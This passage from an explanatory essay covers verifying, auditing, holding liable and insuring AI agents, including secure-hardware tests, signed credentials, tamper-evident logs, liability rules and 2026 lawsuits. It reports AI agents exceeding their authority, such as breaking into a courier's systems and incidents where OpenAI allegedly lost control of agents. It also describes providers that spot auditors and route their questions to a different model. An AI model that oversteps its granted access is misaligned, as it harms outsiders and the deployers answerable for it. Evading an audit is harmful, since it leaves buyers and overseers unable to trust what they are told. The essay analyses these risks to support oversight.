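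This evidence covers only the auditor's questions, so it can't establish which model handled a particular refund. A provider that recognized the auditor could send those questions to the right model and everything else to another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* tests several kinds of statistical check against providers that try to evade them, and suggests secure hardware for stronger guarantees. For an open-weight model, though, these comparisons may be all the retailer needs, particularly if the provider can't tell when it is being audited.

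### Running a test inside secure hardware

Secure hardware can also run the test. Developers don't want to give auditors their weights, and auditors don't want to share questions that developers could train the model on. In a system by Schnabl and colleagues, each side encrypts its files for a server that neither can look inside. The server runs the questions against the model and releases a single score. Its signed report, which goes into a public log, links that score to the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the test software. When a customer later uses the model, the server loads it only if its fingerprint matches, and signs each answer to link it to the tested model.

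Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's secure hardware and was tested on 500 questions from each of three standard tests. Because this hardware had no GPU, it generated only 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. If the retailer wanted Alder to handle 30,000 test cases of 1,000 tokens each, the run would cost about $1,740, which is affordable, but it would take one such machine more than six months.

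Schnabl and colleagues expected secure GPUs to cut the computing overhead to as little as fivefold. Asad and Grunseid have since measured much smaller slowdowns on large models, although they didn't run an audit. South, Camuto and colleagues had already proposed a version without secure hardware in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). It attaches zero-knowledge proofs to test results so that a developer can't claim a score its model didn't get.

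When everything but the score is hidden, a retailer can't tell whether the failures resemble its own cases, and it must rely on someone else's opinion that the questions were good. Schnabl and colleagues also allow a developer to test a compressed model and sell the full one, arguing that the first approximates the second. In their results, the compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly and the full one 58.9%. For safety, the retailer should want a test of the version it will use.

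### Who authorized the agent and what it did

The retailer also needs to control what the agent may do and find out afterwards what it did. But *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that when an agent acts for a member of staff, the system commonly logs the action as that person's own. If Alder issues a strange refund while logged in as the returns manager, the log will attribute it to the manager.

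The remedy is a signed credential that names both the agent and the person it acts for. It can also set limits, such as allowing refunds of up to $200, only on returned orders, until midnight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that expire, that the agent can't pass on, and that deployers check again when the underlying model changes. Some designs in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) go further and give passwords to a separate program instead of the agent. That program makes only the permitted requests. Such limits are more useful than a record of the damage because they protect the retailer even from a careless agent.

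Logs need protection too, since whoever keeps them may want to change them. *Mandato* (2026) proposes chaining the records, so that each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before and altering an old entry breaks every later link. Chaining doesn't help if an action was never logged. According to *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), a signed permission also doesn't prove which outputs came from the agent holding it. A valid signature on a refund shows that Alder was allowed to issue it, but not that Alder checked who was asking.

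Better records could strengthen reputation by making harm easier to trace. In the earlier example with a 1% chance of discovery, people who noticed the harm traced it to the builder only half the time. Perfect tracing would raise the chance only to 2%. Better records would help outsiders least, because an agent that breaks into a courier's system won't present its credentials.

### What is in commercial use

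Secure hardware is the most established of these methods. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes that Google Cloud documents support for protected machines with Nvidia GPUs, and Amazon rents the hardware that Schnabl and colleagues used. A builder could therefore offer attestation today, but it is unclear how many deployers would check the reports.

Proofs are at an earlier stage. Anthropic describes FlashProve as "intermediate progress" and has released the code publicly. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes the August 2026 launch of Attestable, a start-up with $20 million in funding whose published results were still early and came from a single GPU. EigenAI sells a simpler service that runs open models so that the same request always gives the same answer, and a second run can confirm the first. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported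 that the service supported gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

Companies working on agent permissions have concentrated on payments. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists protocols from Google, from OpenAI and Stripe, and from Visa. In Google's version, the user signs a mandate tied to the contents of one transaction, so an agent can't change the amount afterwards. Other researchers have proposed making each mandate single-use, because simultaneous requests might otherwise reuse it. Open agent registries have made less progress, and the ERC-8004 registry intended for independent checks wasn't running in May 2026.

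### What a matching fingerprint leaves open

Proving which model ran does not show that the model is safe. If Birch skips identity checks, secure hardware will still confirm that the agent is Birch. A proof of the model's calculation would also be valid if the retailer's order system had sent the agent false information. Song cites research showing that a provider could even commit to a model whose weights are mostly empty, so that it looks large but does little computation. Every proof would pass because the provider used the weights it had committed to.

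Instead of trusting the builder, the retailer has to trust other parties. With attestation, it relies on the chip maker to protect the maker's signing keys, and a server may combine chips from two makers. Researchers have bypassed the protections of several kinds of secure hardware, so a deployer should reject reports from versions with known flaws. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several makers' hardware and letting each reader decide which results to believe, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model's weights or the audit questions.

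Who publishes the fingerprint matters just as much. If Alder's builder publishes it and nobody else has examined that version, a match shows only that the builder is running the version it claims to run. Anyone can rebuild a program from public source code and confirm its fingerprint, but for a closed model the retailer depends on a tester who had access to the weights or ran the test inside secure hardware.

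In the credence-goods experiments, letting buyers see which treatment they got did little to stop sellers from choosing the wrong one. Attestation gives the retailer similar information by showing which model and rules are running. It should prevent a provider from billing for a large model while running a small one, which is the equivalent of overcharging. But if nobody has tested the version that is running, the retailer, like those buyers, can't tell whether it got the right one.

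The comparison stops holding when a tester the retailer trusts has found that version good enough for handling returns. The retailer then has an independent opinion on which treatment is right, which the buyers in the experiments lacked, and its next check will show if the builder is running a different version. That opinion covers only the failures the tester could find. A matching fingerprint confirms that the retailer has the same agent as the tester, including any faults too rare to appear in the tests.

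## Liability, insurance and deposits

A fault too rare to show up in tests can still cause a large financial loss. The retailer could ask the builder to promise to cover such a loss. The builder's answer would also be some evidence of how reliable the agent is, because the promise costs more to a seller whose product fails more often.

Suppose each builder can offer a warranty that pays the retailer $5,000 for every case its agent badly mishandles. Over 10,000 cases, Alder's builder expects to pay once ($5,000) and Birch's builder ten times ($50,000). If the retailer will pay $20,000 extra for an agent with a warranty, Alder's builder gains $15,000 by offering one, while Birch's builder would lose $30,000. Only Alder's builder offers it, so the retailer can tell the two agents apart without testing either. Birch's builder also has a reason to improve its agent, since it would profit from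 offering the warranty if it could make Birch as safe as Alder for less than $15,000.

Offering a warranty stops being a useful signal if the retailer misses most failures. If it notices only one in five, the warranty costs the builders $1,000 and $10,000, and both will offer it. Paying $25,000 for each failure the retailer notices would restore the original costs, but it would also tempt the retailer to blame its own mistakes on the builder. A careless builder that wrongly believes its agent is safe will also offer the warranty, at least until claims arrive.

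### A builder that can't pay

Sellers in the laboratory markets who had a duty to solve the problem could not escape that duty, but a real builder can run out of money. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies firms that can't pay all the damages a court might award. One example is an electric utility worth $200 million whose nuclear plant could cause about $1 billion in harm.

Suppose an agent builder is in the same position, and a safety measure costing $3 million would cut the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. The measure reduces the expected harm by

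(2% − 1%) × $1 billion = $10 million

But the builder can't lose more than the $200 million it has, so its own expected payments fall by only

(2% − 1%) × $200 million = $2 million

The builder therefore doesn't buy the measure, although it would prevent more than three times its cost in harm.

This calculation assumes strict liability, under which the builder pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the law requires the measure, a builder that buys it escapes liability altogether, which makes the measure worth twice as much to the builder:

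| What the builder can pay | Saving from the measure under strict liability | Under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| $200 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| $1 billion or more | $10 million | $20 million |

The $200 million builder would buy the measure under a negligence rule but not under strict liability. Shavell found that negligence generally gives firms with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care. But a court must be able to determine how careful the builder was. Dated test reports and tamper-evident logs would help a careful builder defend itself, so a negligence rule also gives builders a reason to keep evidence that others can check.

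Neither rule has much effect on a builder with only $5 million, and many small firms that build agents on somebody else's model may be in that position. These firms can also relaunch under a new name fairly cheaply, so liability and reputation are both weak checks on them. A large developer could pay the full $1 billion and would buy the measure under either rule. It might still escape liability by putting a risky product in a subsidiary with few assets, which is why Shavell discusses making parent companies pay.

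A builder with limited assets may also sell an agent that shouldn't be on the market. If the agent's only benefit is a $10 million profit, it isn't worth an expected $20 million in harm. But under strict liability, the builder with $200 million in assets expects to pay only $4 million of that, so it sells the agent anyway. A negligence rule doesn't solve this, because a builder that takes the required care pays nothing for the harm that remains.

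### How contracts divide the losses

Even a rich builder may owe its customers little, because sellers of business software commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees and refuse to pay for indirect losses such as lost sales. Suppose the retailer pays Alder's builder $60,000 a year, and a leak of customers' addresses costs the retailer $2 million. Under such a cap, the retailer bears 97% of the loss. If skipping a safeguard raises the chance of a leak by one percentage point, the expected loss rises by $20,000, but the builder bears only $600 of that. A low cap therefore weakens a rich builder's incentive to take precautions, just as having few assets would.

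The retailer can ask for a higher cap on liability for particular failures, such as data leaks. A higher cap should cost Alder's builder less than Birch's, so the prices they quote may be as informative as a warranty. The retailer can also ask for an indemnity, a promise to cover claims that other people make against the retailer. Large developers commonly indemnify business customers against copyright claims over a model's output, but that indemnity wouldn't cover the retailer if the agent broke into a courier's computers.

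The courier never signed the contract, so the cap doesn't limit what it can claim. Liability can therefore protect outsiders even when a firm would lose little business by harming them, provided they can work out whom to sue. That could be the retailer, the builder or the developer, and the law hasn't settled how to divide liability among them. Hinton (2026), in *When An AI Agent Calls Your Insurer, Who Sent It?*, writes that regulators set the outer limit and leave the rest to contracts and controls. Some firms avoid the question by refusing to deal with outside agents. Hinton cites a report that at least five large American banks block these agents from customers' accounts.

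A company that deploys an AI agent can't count on avoiding liability by blaming the software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The excuse is still in use. Hinton (2026) reports in *When Your AI Calls The Insurer’s AI, Who Owns The Mistake?* that an airline representative declined responsibility for a rebooking email that contradicted the airline's app, saying "AI sends those emails". Amrish Singh, whose company sells AI agents to insurers, told Hinton that the airline should answer for an AI working on its behalf.

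### The legal actions of 2026

On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Attorney General Rob Bonta rejected blaming the machines and said the people who create and operate them must accept responsibility (quoted in Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

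California accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights a community shares. It wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's conduct and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every proven unfair-practice violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

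How much those penalties would deter OpenAI depends on how the court counts violations. The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead found that OpenAI had misled a million customers and counted each customer the same way, they would total $5 billion.

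Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that an OpenAI spokesman responded that the suit singles out the company for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. The spokesman also pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards. The case is at an early stage, and California has not yet proved its allegations.

Florida's suit against OpenAI includes claims for both negligence and strict liability, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. At least eight other states were already suing the company over harm that they say ChatGPT caused its users. These suits concern a chatbot's conversations, but a ruling on whether negligence or strict liability applies could also matter to companies that sell agents.

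The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI under its power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. In October it sent each company a 50-page demand for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic has warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how its models are designed. At last report the FTC was still gathering evidence.

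California and the FTC are both looking at what companies told the public as well as what their models did. If false safety claims bring penalties, buyers have more reason to believe companies' claims. But a company can also reduce its legal risk by promising and publishing less. Xinhua reports that California says OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80-odd incidents.

### What an insurer has to find out

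Insurance could correct the $200 million builder's incentives if the law required the builder to carry $1 billion of cover. A premium equal to the expected claims would be $20 million without the safety measure and $10 million with it, so spending $3 million on the measure would cut the builder's premium by $10 million.

But the insurer must be able to tell whether the builder took the measure. If it can't, it will charge the same premium either way, so a fully insured builder gains nothing from being careful and might take less care than if it had no insurance. An uninsured builder with $200 million at stake would pay $1 million for a measure that reduced its expected payments by $2 million, but a fully insured one wouldn't. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) also found that compulsory insurance improves care when insurers can observe it and weakens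 it when they can't.

Builders with few assets also have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Without insurance, the builder with $200 million in assets expects to pay only $4 million, so four-fifths of a $20 million premium would cover losses it would never have to pay. Someone else, such as the retailer or a regulator, may have to require builders to buy insurance.

Shavell expected insurers to find safety devices easier to check than people's behavior. Alder's refund limit is like a safety device, and secure hardware could confirm that it is in place. It is harder to check how quickly the builder's staff investigate an alert. An insurer therefore needs much the same evidence as the retailer, but it can afford specialists, compare many clients and learn from their claims.

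The insurer's premium could summarize that evidence for the retailer. If an insurer covers $5,000 per serious failure over 30,000 returns a year, it should expect claims of about $15,000 for Alder and $150,000 for Birch, and premiums that differed that much would be informative. If the insurer couldn't tell the agents apart, it would have to charge at least the average of the two, $82,500. Alder's builder would then probably go without insurance, and the insurer would be left with clients like Birch's builder, which is Akerlof's lemons problem again, this time in the insurance market.

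### Who insures agents now

Ordinary insurance policies may not cover losses caused by AI agents. Cyber insurance usually covers only losses from a security event, such as a break-in, but an agent can cause a loss using access that the company gave it. For example, a company might let an agent into its network to fix weaknesses, and the agent might exploit one and expose sensitive data. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reported that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policy wording. Cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their cover instead of excluding AI, although some were discussing exclusions for agents that work as designed but make costly decisions.

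Coverage under other kinds of insurance is narrowing. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most clients of the brokers who sell these policies haven't checked for them. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) says that many other policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims.

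Specialist policies are filling some of the gap. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL cover particular AI risks, such as models that perform badly or give false answers. AIUC both certifies and insures agents, which creates a conflict of interest. In November, Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use agents. It covers the business's own losses and other people's claims when an agent exceeds its authority, skips a required approval, exposes data or drifts, among other failures (Bacudo, 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*). Cowbell sells it on a "non-admitted" basis, which in the United States generally means that no state guarantee fund will pay claims if the insurer fails.

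At least one insurer, the London company Redberry, says it sets premiums by the assessed risk of each deployment (Business Quarter, *Redberry launches liability insurance for AI agents*, 2026). Alder's builder could get a lower premium for its tests and refund limit. But an assessment isn't the same as a measured failure rate, and a builder could also get a discount for having good policies on paper, as with some certificates. The retailer should ask which test results would change the premium, and by how much.

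Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, argues that "The premium becomes the audit". That can be true only of losses the policy covers. Neely repeats the claim that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage, but an insurer that pays at most $5 million per claim has no reason to charge for the other $195 million. The retailer should therefore read the exclusions and the limit before concluding anything from a low premium.

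### Why the premium may be wrong

Insurers have few past claims to learn from. Suppose an insurer covers 200 similar agents and four have a serious claim in the first year. Its best estimate of the claim rate is 2% a year, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 5%. A premium based on that estimate might be four times what it should be, or less than half. The insurer could combine several years of claims, but by then its clients may be using different models.

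Many agents also share a model, so they may fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, claims will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. If a single fault in the shared model causes all of them, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Its average cost is the same, but an insurer with $200 million could not pay the claims in that year. Like Shavell's utility, it is judgment proof and has too little reason to worry about the worst case.

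This danger is realistic because most leading agents run on three model families. Insurers could limit how many clients they accept on each family or pass some of the risk to larger insurers. They could also exclude such events, and Claims Journal reports that some in the industry are discussing exclusions for losses that one model or platform causes at many companies. Such exclusions would keep insurers solvent but leave deployers without cover when a shared fault hit many of them at once.

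Finally, insurance can make the insured less careful. If a policy repaid every mistaken refund, the retailer might raise the agent's limit from $200 to $2,000 so that its staff had fewer refunds to approve. A deductible on each loss would discourage this. The insurer can also monitor the agent. *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor every agent a client runs, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk. Agents may be easier to supervise this way than employees, because a program can check each action before it takes effect. But an insurer that pays for mistaken refunds and not for lost customers may block too many valid refunds.

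### Deposits, and who decides that an agent failed

A builder can also put down a deposit that it loses if its agent fails. Developers discussing the ERC-8004 agent registry have proposed this. The deposit remains available even if the builder goes bankrupt or starts again under a new name, and nobody has to judge the agent's quality beforehand.

A deposit, like the threat of lost customers, deters a builder from skimping only if its size, multiplied by the added chance of losing it, exceeds what the builder saves. Suppose the builder saves $10,000 a quarter by not rerunning its tests, and this raises the chance of a serious failure by two percentage points. The deposit must exceed $500,000 if every failure can be proved, or $5 million if only one in ten can.

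Few small builders could spare that much, even if their agents were excellent. Shavell raised a similar objection to minimum asset requirements for firms. A chemical plant might cause millions of dollars in damage but have expected losses of only $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude some firms that could afford the expected losses. Insurance is easier on newcomers because each pays a premium based on its expected losses instead of setting aside enough for the worst case, but the insurer has to be able to estimate those losses.

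Somebody also has to decide whether the agent failed. The retailer has a reason to say it did if it would receive the deposit, and the builder has a reason to blame the retailer's settings. Even a neutral arbitrator will sometimes be wrong. Suppose customers make 99 unfounded complaints about each agent, plus one valid complaint about Alder and ten about Birch. An arbitrator who decides 95% of cases correctly would rule against Alder about six times and against Birch about 14 times. Most of the rulings against Alder would be mistakes, and Birch would appear to fail about two and a half times as often as Alder instead of ten times as often. Charging a fee for failed complaints would discourage unfounded ones, but it might also discourage customers who have a good case and little evidence.

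A program can settle some disputes. If the builder promises that Alder will never issue a refund above $200 without approval, a signed payment record can prove a violation. An attestation report could show that the builder had switched to an untested version. But a program can't easily decide whether the agent should have recognized a persuasive stranger as a thief. Deposits therefore work best for narrow promises that a machine can check, and a person will still have to decide most disputes about an agent's judgment.
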